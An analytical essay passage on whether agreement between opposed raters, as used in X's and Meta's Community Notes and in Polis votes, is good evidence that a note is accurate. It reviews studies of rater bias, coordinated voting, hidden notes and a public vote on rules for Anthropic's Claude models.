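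Ovadya's argument about incentives would predict the decline in division, but the evidence for it is limited because the number of people rating notes roughly doubled between the two periods and other things on the platform also changed. The decline in clustering persisted among contributors who were active throughout, so turnover cannot fully explain it. The increase in hostile ratings may have come from another incentive. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the final outcome, and Bertani and colleagues suggest that finding an obvious flaw in a note takes less effort than checking its sources.

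X still uses the 2022 model as its core scorer but now runs several other scorers alongside it, partly to handle contributors in different regions and languages. Each scorer still places people on a single viewpoint axis. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) ran X's official code on the full history of ratings up to 5 May 2026 and used the core scorer's note intercept as its measure of helpfulness. Wojcik and colleagues had expected to add axes as the number of contributors grew. The data have since grown, and *Two Fault Lines* includes a check on 1.57 million notes and 672,000 raters, but it had to extend the model to get a second axis.

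In November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, X also announced a pilot of a new method for combining its scores, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions.

According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), a note now generally needs at least ten ratings to appear, though five can be enough to mark it as not helpful. X lets AI systems write notes, but only ratings from contributors can make a note visible. In an evaluation from 2 to 29 June 2026, 54% of notes still labeled "needs more ratings" had fewer than ten ratings. The label therefore covers both notes with plenty of ratings but no agreement across viewpoints and notes that few people have rated. An auditor who assumes the bridging score rejected every hidden note will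 blame the formula for notes that are hidden because they have too few ratings.

### Meta's version

Meta announced its own Community Notes in March 2025 for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As of 9 September 2026, the feature had fully launched only in the United States, where it had replaced the company's third-party fact-checking programme, and Meta was beginning to test it in 16 Latin American countries. According to Meta's description of the system, *Community Notes*, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful. Meta infers disagreement only from contributors' rating histories, and a contributor's ratings start to count after the tenth. A note's status can change for two weeks after publication and then locks.

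Meta's reasons differ from Baxter's. Meta says that it does not want to be an arbiter of truth, and that its method ensures notes reflect a range of perspectives and reduces the risk of bias. It says it aims to show people information they find helpful, but it does not claim that agreement across viewpoints identifies accurate notes. Its case rests mostly on fairness, which brings it nearer to the definitional reading, although the company also says it will launch in the test countries only once it is confident that the product works well. In the United States, Meta has replaced a system for checking facts with one it justifies by the range of people who agree.

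Outsiders can test X's claims more easily than Meta's. X publishes its scoring code, notes and ratings, so anyone can recompute an intercept and see which raters produced it. Meta says it values transparency and is still working out how best to share information about its system's performance.

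## When agreement between opposed groups counts as evidence

Baxter's claim that agreement between usual opponents marks a note as very accurate needs an argument, and the usual one is about bias.

Take the post about the halved police budget again, and suppose the note under it says that the mayor cut the budget by only 4%. The mayor's supporters like this note and would probably like it even if the figure were wrong. The mayor's opponents dislike it, so they have every reason to open the published budget and look for a mistake. If they find one, they will reject the note. If they don't, some will reject it anyway, but others will concede that it is right. The general argument goes like this:

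1. People tend to err in the direction that suits their side. They accept flattering falsehoods too readily and embarrassing truths too reluctantly.
2. Opposed sides therefore err in different directions about the same claim.
3. A false claim that flatters one side usually embarrasses the other, so few false claims win approval from both.
4. A true claim may embarrass one side too, but some people on that side will accept it because it is true.
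5. Joint approval is therefore more common among true claims than among false ones, and anyone who observes it should become more confident that the claim is true.

How strongly joint approval supports a claim depends on whether the side the claim embarrasses rejects false claims more often than true ones. If that side rejects both equally often, joint approval is hardly better evidence than approval from the side the claim flatters.

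Peng and Grimmelmann (2024), in *Rescuing Counterspeech*, give a version of the argument for corrections to false posts. They imagine one group that tends to believe a false post and another that doubts it. A reply that pleases only the believers probably repeats the falsehood, and one that pleases only the doubters probably corrects it but changes no minds. A reply that pleases both is likely to correct the post and persuade the people it misled. This is a good reason to expect bridging notes to be persuasive, but it assumes that the post is false. If the post were true, a misleading note that won over both groups would talk the believers out of a correct belief. Ruling that out requires the believers to be better at resisting false corrections than true ones, which is the fourth step again.

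### The argument in numbers

Some invented probabilities show how strong the evidence could be. Suppose that half of all notes are accurate and that every note flatters one of two sides, each equally often. The flattered side approves of a note with probability 0.9 if it is accurate and 0.8 if it is not. The other side approves with probability 0.5 if the note is accurate and 0.1 if it is not. Suppose also that the two sides judge each note independently of each other.

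Both sides then approve of an accurate note with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and of an inaccurate one with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Joint approval is therefore 5.6 times as likely for accurate notes as for inaccurate ones. Approval from one side, say the left, is much weaker evidence. Half the notes flatter the left, so it approves of 70% of accurate notes (the average of 0.9 and 0.5) and 45% of inaccurate ones. That ratio is only 1.6. Someone who starts from even odds should put the chance of accuracy at about 85% after learning that both sides approve, and at 61% after learning only that the left approves.

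Nearly all of this evidence comes from the side the note embarrasses. That side approves of accurate notes five times as often as inaccurate ones, while for the flattered side the ratio is only 1.1. A designer who knew which side each note flattered could ask only the other side and reach 83%. Bridging does slightly better without anyone having to label the notes.

The two sides can also share a mistake. Suppose that 30% of inaccurate notes repeat a wrong figure from a newspaper that both sides trust, and that each side approves of such a note with probability 0.7. Both sides then approve of it almost half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and the overall chance that both approve of an inaccurate note rises from 0.08 to 0.20.

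| What the observer learns | Probability if accurate | Probability if inaccurate | Ratio | Chance of accuracy, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given side approves | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.6 | 61% |
| Both sides approve | 0.45 | 0.08 | 5.6 | 85% |
| Both sides approve, and 30% of inaccurate notes rest on a shared mistake | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 69% |

Joint approval is still better evidence than one side's approval, but it is now much weaker. In this example, shared mistakes make up 30% of all inaccurate notes but 72% of those that both sides approve. An auditor who samples published notes for errors should therefore look first at subjects on which both sides read the same sources or hold the same assumptions.

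The proportion of notes that are accurate to begin with also matters. Without shared mistakes, a note that both groups approve has an 85% chance of being accurate if half of all notes are accurate, but only a 58% chance if one in five is. The same score can therefore be much less trustworthy on a site with careless authors than on one with careful authors.

### Condorcet and shared sources

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about majority votes between a right and a wrong option. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such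 voters, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Jury theorems assume that there is a fact about which option is correct, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls their central philosophical commitment. A budget figure clearly has a correct value, but it is harder to say whether a rule for an AI system does.

Partisan raters violate Condorcet's assumption of competence. If the probabilities above are those of individual raters, each rater on the left is right only 20% of the time about an inaccurate note that flatters the left, so a majority of eleven such raters will approve it about 99% of the time. Adding more raters from the left makes that mistake even more likely. On the right, where each rater approves the note with probability 0.1, a majority of eleven will approve it only about three times in 10,000. If a note needs a majority on each side, accurate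 notes are about 1,700 times more likely to be approved than inaccurate ones, as long as the sides share no mistakes.

A ratio that large should arouse suspicion, because it assumes that raters err independently. Raters who never speak to one another can still err together because of common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and even noise or heat in the room, and notes that the resulting correlation is usually positive, so one voter's error makes others more likely. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that shared evidence is the normal case in courtrooms and in many expert panels. If that evidence points to the wrong man, additional jurors will mostly be misled in the same way.

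If 30% of inaccurate notes again rest on a mistake that both sides share, the ratio for eleven raters falls from about 1,700 to 2.0, below the 2.2 for a single rater on each side. The extra raters block nearly all the partisan errors, but they make shared mistakes more likely to pass, since a majority on each side will usually approve them. X's minimum number of ratings therefore protects readers much better against chance and one-sided voting than against errors shared by the whole pool of raters.

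### What the groups and raters must be like

The argument depends on the groups making different errors, but left and right often rate things alike. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) compared liberals' and conservatives' average ratings of the same items. The averages had a correlation of 0.82 across all items, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and 0.69 on the political items in one of the two collections. When raters searched for evidence or reviewed it, the overall correlation rose to about 0.9, and individual raters' judgments moved somewhat closer to those of journalists. This suggests that facts drew the two sides together, although on the other collection research hardly changed how well they agreed. Where liberals and conservatives already rate nearly alike, the second side's approval adds little to the first's, so the case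 for bridging is strongest on political items.

The groups must also be opposed on the matter in question. *Two Fault Lines* gave each rater and note on X two viewpoint numbers instead of one. The second number improved predictions of held-out ratings by 6%, while a third added almost nothing. The paper interprets the first number as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. On notes about COVID and Ukraine, a second rater number learned entirely from other topics improved predictions more than the first did, although the paper cautions that this does not prove that it measures institutional trust. If trust is what divides people over vaccines, a note that persuades both left and right may still have persuaded only people who trust health agencies, or only people who don't.

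The current rule catches much of this. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that split raters least on the second scale and 11.7% of those that split them most. But a split can appear only if people from both ends of the second scale rate the note. If everyone who rates a vaccine note distrusts health agencies, neither scale will show any disagreement.

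For agreement to count as evidence, raters have to judge the property that the score is supposed to indicate. Goyal and colleagues argue that some raters' ratings contain no information about quality once leniency and ideology are accounted for. They therefore estimate how closely each rater's remaining judgments follow the quality estimates from everyone's ratings, and give more influence to raters who follow them closely. On heavily rated notes from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election, their method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy. But they had no outside measure of quality, so accuracy here means consistency with estimates from other ratings. The method can reduce the influence of careless raters, but it would give extra weight to someone who reliably makes the same mistake as everyone else.

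Approvals must also be sincere. Boaz Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists signed it although they disagreed sharply about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. They would probably have agreed publicly whatever the truth was, so their agreement was poor evidence of it.

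*Bridging Systems* warns that adversaries on a platform are likely to use fake or manipulated accounts to influence the ranking. Community Notes is vulnerable to this because its model treats a new rater as neutral until enough ratings accumulate, and Goyal and colleagues point out that a neutral rater looks like the kind of evaluator whose opinion should count most. Even modest manipulation would greatly weaken the evidence from joint approval. In the example above, suppose that a campaign supplies the embarrassed side's approval for one inaccurate note in five. The ratio for joint approval then falls from 5.6 to 2.0, about as far as it fell because of shared mistakes.

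### Bland statements, shared prejudices and unwelcome truths

Joint approval might reward vagueness more than truth. "The council should treat all road users fairly" could please drivers and cyclists because each reads their own policy into it. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements bridge better. They measured ambiguity by asking whether a statement permits or forbids each of several concrete cases. A statement scores 0 if every rater reaches the same clear verdict on every case and 1 if the verdicts split evenly. Language models wrote the cases and acted as the raters. The team then compared the scores with voting in the Taiwanese Polis conversation on Uber and three on climate policy in Austria.

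More ambiguous statements did not reliably win more support across the two opinion groups in any of the four conversations. The team also used ratings from a British experiment with the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a small group might agree on. There, as statements became more ambiguous, fewer people strongly agreed and more agreed slightly or stayed neutral, while disagreement changed little.

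This is useful evidence against the objection, but it has limits. The simulated scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human raters' scores on twenty policies about campus speech, and the team did not check them against human ratings of the Polis statements. The comparisons are also observational and don't adjust for statement length or machine translation. Polis could hide some of the cooling because it records "slightly agree" and "strongly agree" as the same vote.

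A precise statement can also be bland because everyone already accepts it. *Two Fault Lines* reports that 27.2% of notes on X about scams and fraud appear, compared with 6.7% of notes about immigration. This suggests that raters on both sides easily recognise a fraud. Left and right have no obvious reason to err in opposite directions about a fake giveaway, so the argument from opposed biases adds little there. Their agreement is still evidence, but only as agreement between any two competent judges would be. If the designer's outside standard is accuracy, a true but obvious note isn't a false positive. It is one only if the designer wanted notes that tell readers something new, which the score doesn't test.

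Shared prejudice is a harder problem for the argument. One reply comes from the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who argues about scientific consensus that people with many different biases are very unlikely to converge on one falsehood, so knowledge explains their agreement better. Miller answers with the history of stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, but the main cause was a bacterium. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology implied that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. These largely independent influences all favoured the same mistake. Miller adds that groups with many interests are almost bound to agree about something now and then.

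On a platform that scores many thousands of notes, some false notes will suit both camps for unrelated reasons. Bridging filters out only errors that divide the camps, so it will miss these. Miller argues that, besides agreement among diverse people, the evidence should come from varied sources that appear to support the same conclusion. The parties should also share standards of evidence, which may be difficult for camps that distrust each other's newspapers. He was writing about communities of researchers, and contributors who rate notes in a few seconds will often fall short of all these conditions. A designer can partly address this by recruiting raters who differ in more than party and by checking whether several notes that both camps like all cite the same source.

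The reverse problem arises when a true claim offends one side. In the example, 55% of accurate notes fail to win joint approval, and so do 92% of inaccurate ones. A note that fails therefore still has a 37% chance of being accurate, down from 50%. Failure is weak evidence against a note, and a designer who treats it as a finding of inaccuracy claims far more than the ratings support. Joint approval can still serve as evidence of quality if people take a high score as a sign of accuracy and a low one as no verdict. But readers who needed a rejected note still don't get it, and only measurement can show how many such notes there are.

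On some subjects, even a high score would be weak evidence that a note is accurate. Suppose the side a note embarrasses is so hostile that it approves of 10% of accurate notes and 10% of inaccurate ones. Joint approval then has a probability of 0.09 for accurate notes and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, so it raises the chance that a note is accurate from 50% to only 53%.

Raters also respond to tone. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that a rating reflects a note's quality, tone and bias as well as the rater's prior beliefs. Their model can subtract the part that depends on viewpoint, but a tone that appeals to everyone stays in the intercept along with accuracy. This doesn't weaken the argument if careful writers also tend to be accurate. But authors can learn a calm, neutral style, and they have a reason to do so if the platform shows notes with broad appeal.

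Suppose every author does so, and that the side a note embarrasses now approves of accurate notes with probability 0.7 and of inaccurate ones with probability 0.3. The flattered side's approval rates stay the same. The two sides then jointly approve of 63% of accurate notes, up from 45%, but also of 24% of inaccurate ones, up from 8%. The chance that a jointly approved note is accurate drops from 85% to 72%, even though more of the accurate notes are published. A designer could ask raters about accuracy and tone separately and compute the bridging score from the accuracy answers, and Birdwatch already let raters tick reasons for their verdicts. People who like a note's tone may still be quicker to call it accurate, so an auditor should not take a rising share of published notes as a sign that notes are improving.

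## Checking bridging scores against an outside standard

To learn whether agreement between opponents identifies good notes, someone has to judge the notes without using their scores. The ideal test would draw one random sample of notes that X published and another of notes that it kept hidden. Professional fact-checkers would then judge both without knowing which was which. The first sample would reveal false positives and the second false negatives. The test needs both because, even if 90% of published notes turned out to be accurate, that would be evidence for the score only if the hidden notes were less accurate.

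Most studies cover only one of the two samples, and many use a standard other than accuracy. Nearly all concern Community Notes, because a note usually corrects a factual claim and X publishes the ratings. A fact-checker can verify much less in a Polis statement about, for example, when delivery vans may enter a street.

### Notes that the score selects

Twitter ran the first tests itself, in the survey experiments that Wojcik and colleagues used to compare formulas. The December 2021 wave, with 7,387 respondents, helped the team choose among eight candidate algorithms. Each algorithm ranked recent notes, and the team took 75 that at least one had placed in its top 20%. It then dropped notes on deleted posts and others unsuited to a survey, which left 38. Respondents who saw notes the bridging model chose were 41% less likely to agree with the post than respondents who saw no note. For notes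 that passed the old 84% rule, the figure was 22%, the same as the average for notes from all the candidates.

The April 2022 wave, with 15,935 respondents, tested the chosen algorithm on 46 newer notes. This time the notes cut agreement by about 26%.

The drop from 41% to 26% has at least two likely causes. One is that the team lowered the bar for April, admitting notes that scored too low for Twitter to display. The other is selection, because the algorithm with the best result among several candidates has probably benefited from chance. If eight algorithms all truly cut agreement by 25%, and chance moved each measurement with a standard deviation of ten points, the best-looking one would show a cut of about 39% on average. The real candidates picked overlapping notes, so the inflation was probably smaller, but the April figure is the safer estimate of what the algorithm does. However,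 the April wave included only notes that the new algorithm had scored well, so the comparison with the old rule rests on December, and on fewer than 38 notes for each algorithm. With thousands of respondents, the average for those notes is precise, but it is a much less certain guide to other notes.

A separate group of respondents rated how helpful the notes were. In December, Democrats found the bridging model's notes about three percentage points more helpful than those from the other methods, and Republicans about ten points more. Republicans still found the notes less helpful than Democrats did. In April, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

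The results also depended on the question. Wojcik and colleagues asked respondents both whether they agreed with the post's claim and whether the post was accurate. On the accuracy question, the notes had no substantial or statistically significant effect. The team suspects that some people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still call the post accurate because they think it conveys a larger truth. That may be right, but an auditor who had asked only about accuracy would have concluded that the notes had little effect. Anyone testing a bridging score should choose the outside standard before seeing the results.

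Twitter later ran a randomized test on the live site. Users who were shown notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the annotated posts than users who were not. This shows that notes change behaviour, but leaves open whether notes chosen by another formula would have done the same.

None of these experiments checked whether the notes were true. In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues had experts do so for displayed notes on one subject, COVID-19 vaccines. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) cites the study as evidence that X's algorithm selects accurate notes. Expert review is the most direct way to check for false positives, but displayed notes could also be accurate because their authors were careful. Checking only displayed notes also leaves out most of what contributors wrote, since X published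 only 9.0% of the COVID and vaccine notes in the data behind *Two Fault Lines*. Vaccines also have a large official literature to check against, and contributors may do worse on subjects without one, such as a video from a war zone.

Other research tests the raters. Jennifer Allen and colleagues showed in 2021 that ratings from small, politically balanced groups of laypeople can predict whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. This supports the idea that a mixed crowd has information about accuracy. But the study didn't test bridging, because the researchers averaged the ratings and didn't require a headline to win support from both sides. They also chose who rated what, whereas contributors on X decide which notes to rate.

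Contributors' own verdicts also look fairly good. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026), a research review, reports that contributors and professional fact-checkers often classify the same posts the same way. This comparison also evaluates the contributors without testing the formula that combines their ratings.

Source quality is an easier standard to apply, since a researcher can look up a website's reputation without investigating each note. According to the literature review in *Two Fault Lines*, the odds that raters judge a note helpful are 2.33 times higher if it links to an external source, and raters rate notes lower for linking to heavily biased sources on either side. These habits should help accuracy, but they don't help when a respected source is wrong, which is the shared mistake that bridging is worst at catching.

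In a more recent outside check, Bertani and colleagues drew 160 notes at random, 80 from before the switch to bridging and 80 from after it. Online evaluators read each note with its post and judged whether it was helpful, giving ten verdicts per note. The later notes scored higher, with a mean of 28.8 against 15.5 and a median of 40 against 20, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). With so few notes, a real improvement of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

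Even a clearer result would not have tested the score, because the sample ignored whether the algorithm had marked a note helpful. The study compares what contributors wrote in the two periods, which bears on Ovadya's argument that a ranking rule changes what people produce. To test how well the score selects notes, the same evaluators would need to compare notes the algorithm marked helpful with notes it did not.

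### Notes that the score rejects

The best-known figure on false negatives comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the group reported that X never showed users 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 American presidential election.

If that figure is roughly right, being hidden doesn't show that an election note is bad. But a score can miss most accurate notes and still strongly favour them. X published 7.4% of all the election notes in *Two Fault Lines*, so if it published 26% of the accurate ones, accurate notes were about three and a half times as likely to appear as election notes in general. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different samples and periods. We also don't know what share of inaccurate election notes X published, so we can't say how much publication should raise a reader's confidence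 in an election note.

The 2026 Los Angeles mayoral primary shows how this failure happens. After the June vote, posts on X falsely claimed that an update of 24,000 late votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that none of the fifty notes written to debunk the claim appeared, because raters could not agree on facts that anyone could verify. The argument from opposed biases holds only if some people accept a correction because it is true, even when it embarrasses their side, and here too few did. One case, selected because the system failed, can't show how often this happens, but it does rule out the explanation that no one had written a suitable note.

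*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) compares the algorithm's viewpoint scale with independent estimates of political positions in 13 countries, using all 1.9 million notes up to March 2025 and 135 million ratings. The scale matched left-right positions well. Notes were less likely to appear on more polarising content, including around recent elections.

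The arithmetic of the score explains why they call this a matter of design. In the simplified ten-rating example, the intercept is close to the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus 0.15 for the general mood. If 95% of one side approves of a note, it needs approval from about one in six people on the other side to reach 0.40. If only one in ten approves, the note stays hidden no matter how accurate it is or how many people rate it.

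Whether hiding these notes is an error depends on the standard. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti use the term "undermoderation", which implies that the posts needed a correction, while Coleman doubts that a correct note is worth showing if it will not inform people.

The same problem appears outside fact-checking. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues applied bridging to 70 million links shared on Facebook. A simple version put higher-quality websites at the top of the ranking, but it also pushed down links about controversial topics.

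The same calculation can produce both effects. Suppose 60% of people on each side like a recipe, 40% on each side like a well-sourced article about immigration, and 10% on each side like a poor article on the same subject. Multiplying the two sides' approval rates gives scores of 0.36, 0.16 and 0.01. The good article scores well above the poor one, which is the gain in quality. But the recipe scores above both, so on a feed with plenty of recipes, few people will see the good article.

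Milli and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants to keep the range of topics may have to take topic into account, for instance by comparing immigration articles only with one another. That would fix the example, but the designer would then have to decide where one topic ends and another begins, and how much of the feed each should get. Ratings can't determine either. Community Notes faces a similar choice, because one threshold for every subject favours notes about scams over notes about elections.

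Some notes stay hidden because they have too few ratings, not because raters disagree. *Two Fault Lines* checked this for notes in Greek script. X published 7.76% of them, compared with 10.85% of all notes, and the median Greek note had 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. After an adjustment that gave the Greek notes the same spread of rating counts as the rest, their published share rose to 11.68%, slightly above the overall share. Of the ten language communities in the study, only Hindi remained below the overall share after this adjustment, at 9.29%. Recruiting more raters would therefore address the shortage directly, while lowering the threshold for small languages would not, and would make it easier for an organised group to get notes published where few others are rating.

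*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the lack of an agreed standard by simulating the whole system, so the researchers decide which notes are helpful and know every error the algorithm makes. Across thousands of simulated datasets, X's algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes, and its results depended heavily on how biased the raters were. The size of the error is only as realistic as the simulated raters, but the tendency to suppress helpful notes agrees with the evidence from real notes and with the designers' stated preference for missing good notes over showing bad ones.

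### A second line of disagreement

Community Notes places people on a single viewpoint axis, but *Two Fault Lines* found a second, which it interpreted as trust in institutions. The paper, by Andreas Andreou and Michael Sirivianos, uses X's public data of 14 June 2026. Applying Birdwatch's usual minimums of five ratings per note and ten per rater left 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the model once with one viewpoint number for each rater and note, and once with two.

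Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the second number's gain in prediction was an artifact of the method by repeating the exercise on scrambled data. They kept the set of notes each rater had judged but shuffled the verdicts at random. On the scrambled data, the second number predicted nothing, yet it still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' fitted positions. An auditor who looked only at that share would have mistaken noise for a second line of disagreement. On the real data, the second number improved predictions in every repetition of the test.

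The second line is detectable, but its label, institutional trust, is less certain because it rests largely on where topics fall. Notes about COVID and Ukraine lie furthest out, while notes about immigration lie near the neutral point, although immigration splits left from right more sharply than any other topic. Andreou and Sirivianos did not ask raters about trust, and they list other explanations they could not exclude. The second line may partly reflect how lenient raters are, or how extreme they are on the first line. It may also be partly regional, since raters' positions on it vary with the region and language groups that X assigns.

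To see what this means for publication, the pair took the fifth of notes that divided left from right the least, which should do well under bridging. They sorted these notes into five equal groups by distance from the neutral point on the second line, then checked which ones X had published. Notes far from that point also attract fewer ratings, with a mean of 58 against 118 for notes near it, so the pair repeated the comparison for notes with more and more ratings.

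| Minimum ratings per note | Published, least split on the second line | Published, most split on the second line |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic five | 45.8% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 63.1% | 6.1% |
| 50 | 71.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 71.5% | 11.7% |

Part of the gap comes from a shortage of ratings, since the ratio between the columns shrinks from about 17 to about 6 as the minimum number of ratings rises. The rest remains even among notes that many people have rated.

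A two-line model with the current rule would hide the same notes as X's one-line model, so the fits do not support the conclusion that the one-line model wrongly hides them. As notes move outward on the second line, the average note intercept falls from 0.79 to 0.58 in the one-line model and from 0.80 to 0.56 in the two-line model. These intercepts are not on the same scale as X's threshold of 0.40.

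For example, ten people rate a note about vaccine side effects. The five who trust health agencies approve of it, and the five who distrust them reject it. Left and right are equally common in both camps, so the one-line model misses the split and treats the ratings as if half the raters simply dislike the note. With the settings of the earlier ten-rating examples, the intercept is 0.34. A two-line model would represent the split over trust on its second line, but the intercept would stay at 0.34 because the average of the two camps is the same.

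An auditor reading the one-line model's output therefore could not tell the vaccine note from notes that are mildly unpopular everywhere. With the second number, the auditor could pick out the notes that divide people by trust and send a sample to fact-checkers.

Andreou and Sirivianos did not check accuracy, and they caution that some of these notes may be less helpful on their merits. The vaccine note's low score is right if the distrustful half rejected the note because it misstated a study's findings. If they rejected it because it cited a health agency, the note is a false negative if the standard is accuracy, but a correct rejection if the standard is that a wide range of people should find a note helpful.

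They also leave open what X should do. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting agreement across either would be more permissive. Under the permissive rule, a note could appear because people who trust institutions and people who don't both like it, even though the left approves and the right objects. X now publishes only 0.45% of the notes that divide people in that way. On the evidential reading, the better rule is the one that publishes more accurate notes per mistake, which a fact-checked sample could show. On the definitional reading, no such test exists, because someone has to decide which divisions a consensus must cross, and the ratings alone can't settle that.

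### Notes that lose their place

A bridging score changes as new ratings arrive, so a note can appear on X and later disappear. Chuai and colleagues followed 437,396 notes over about a year and a half, up to July 2024. X displayed 43,782 of them, and 13,202 of those (30.2%) later lost their helpful status.

The odds of disappearing were about 17% higher for notes on health posts and 18% higher for notes on political posts, but about 31% lower for notes on science posts and 20% lower for notes on economic posts. Notes disappeared more often on posts by left-leaning authors than on posts by right-leaning ones, and more often on posts by people with large followings.

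The team counted ratings in 15-minute steps from four hours before a note was displayed to four hours after. Display immediately raised the rate of rating by 17% for notes that later kept their status and by 90% for notes that later lost it. Raters whose past judgments resembled the note author's became more favourable, while raters with opposed records became less favourable. The opposed group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this window, but when the team reran X's algorithm without those ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had lost their status.

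Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarised or strategic rating and secondarily because they are poor. Their best evidence is that opposed raters turned against notes that cited high-quality websites. But they did not check the notes' accuracy, and a note can misuse a good source. The rerun is weaker evidence, because removing a note's critics would raise the score of a bad note as well as a good one.

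Notes may also vanish without any bad faith among raters. X displays a note when its score first crosses the threshold, and scores based on a few ratings are unstable, so some notes will cross by chance and fall back as more ratings arrive. If early raters came mostly from one side, later ratings from the other side belatedly apply the test that bridging was supposed to provide. Fact-checking a random sample of vanished and surviving notes would separate the explanations. Polarised rating or chance would be the likelier cause if the vanished notes were equally accurate, whereas lower accuracy would mean that later ratings had been removing worse notes.

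An auditor should record when each score was read. A false-positive rate estimated from notes sampled on the day they appear will include the 30% that may not last, while a sample taken a month later will miss any that did not last, even though readers saw them.

### Organised voting

Everything so far assumes that raters give their own opinions. *Gaming Consensus*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used historical data from X to study what a group could do by coordinating its ratings to imitate agreement between opposed sides. It found that such a group could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the publication threshold with fewer than ten ratings each.

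This is a serious weakness in the core model, which Meta's version also uses, but the figure is an upper estimate for that model alone. X and Meta add components that look for abuse and organised groups, and the team behind the paper has since added defences to X's algorithm, so the figure doesn't measure how often manipulation succeeds today. It does show that a high intercept on its own is poor evidence of sincere agreement when few people have rated a note. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, a small number of biased or coordinated raters could also keep helpful notes from appearing.

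Organised voting weakens the case for treating bridging scores as evidence of quality more than ordinary bias does. Biased raters make scores less reliable on particular subjects, which an auditor can identify and discount. Organisers can choose their subjects, and will probably pick those where a false note does the most damage. An average error rate from a quiet month would therefore be a poor guide to the error rate in the week before an election. Organised voting also weakens the case for treating the scores as a definition of consensus, because staged approval doesn't come from the people the group imitates.

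Meta's Oversight Board addressed this risk in an advisory opinion, after Meta asked which countries to leave out as it extends Community Notes beyond the United States. The Board observes that the programme depends on diverse, independent contributors rating in good faith, so that their consensus can roughly indicate accuracy. It doubts that this holds in countries where organisers have repeatedly run large networks of deceptive accounts, and recommends that Meta initially omit those countries. It also advises extreme caution where the divisions that drive violence cannot be reduced to a single axis, because a note could then win agreement among majority groups while misleading readers about a minority.

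The Board could not test any of this on Meta's notes. Meta gave it some general figures in confidence, such as the number of contributors and the average time a note took to reach consensus, but no ratings. Meta told the Board it plans to publish data comparable to X's, including the text of notes and the ratings for each, which would let outsiders run the same checks on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

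## Choosing rules for AI systems by bridging

Since 2023, several projects have used public votes to choose rules for AI systems on questions such as whether a chatbot should admit its flaws or when it should tell a user to call an ambulance. A fact-checker can check the claims in a Community Note, but nobody can look up the correct rule for a chatbot, so it is less clear what a high bridging score for a rule would be evidence of.

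### A constitution written on Polis

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. The model being trained then learns to give answers like the better ones. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which members of the public supplied the principles.

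Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants voted on Polis on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The researchers wrote 21 opening statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution, and participants could add their own after casting 30 votes. Participants cast 38,252 votes in all. Moderators removed duplicate, offensive, unintelligible and irrelevant statements, leaving 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot had no way to report anything.

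Polis found two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. Group-informed consensus scores for the statements ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70.

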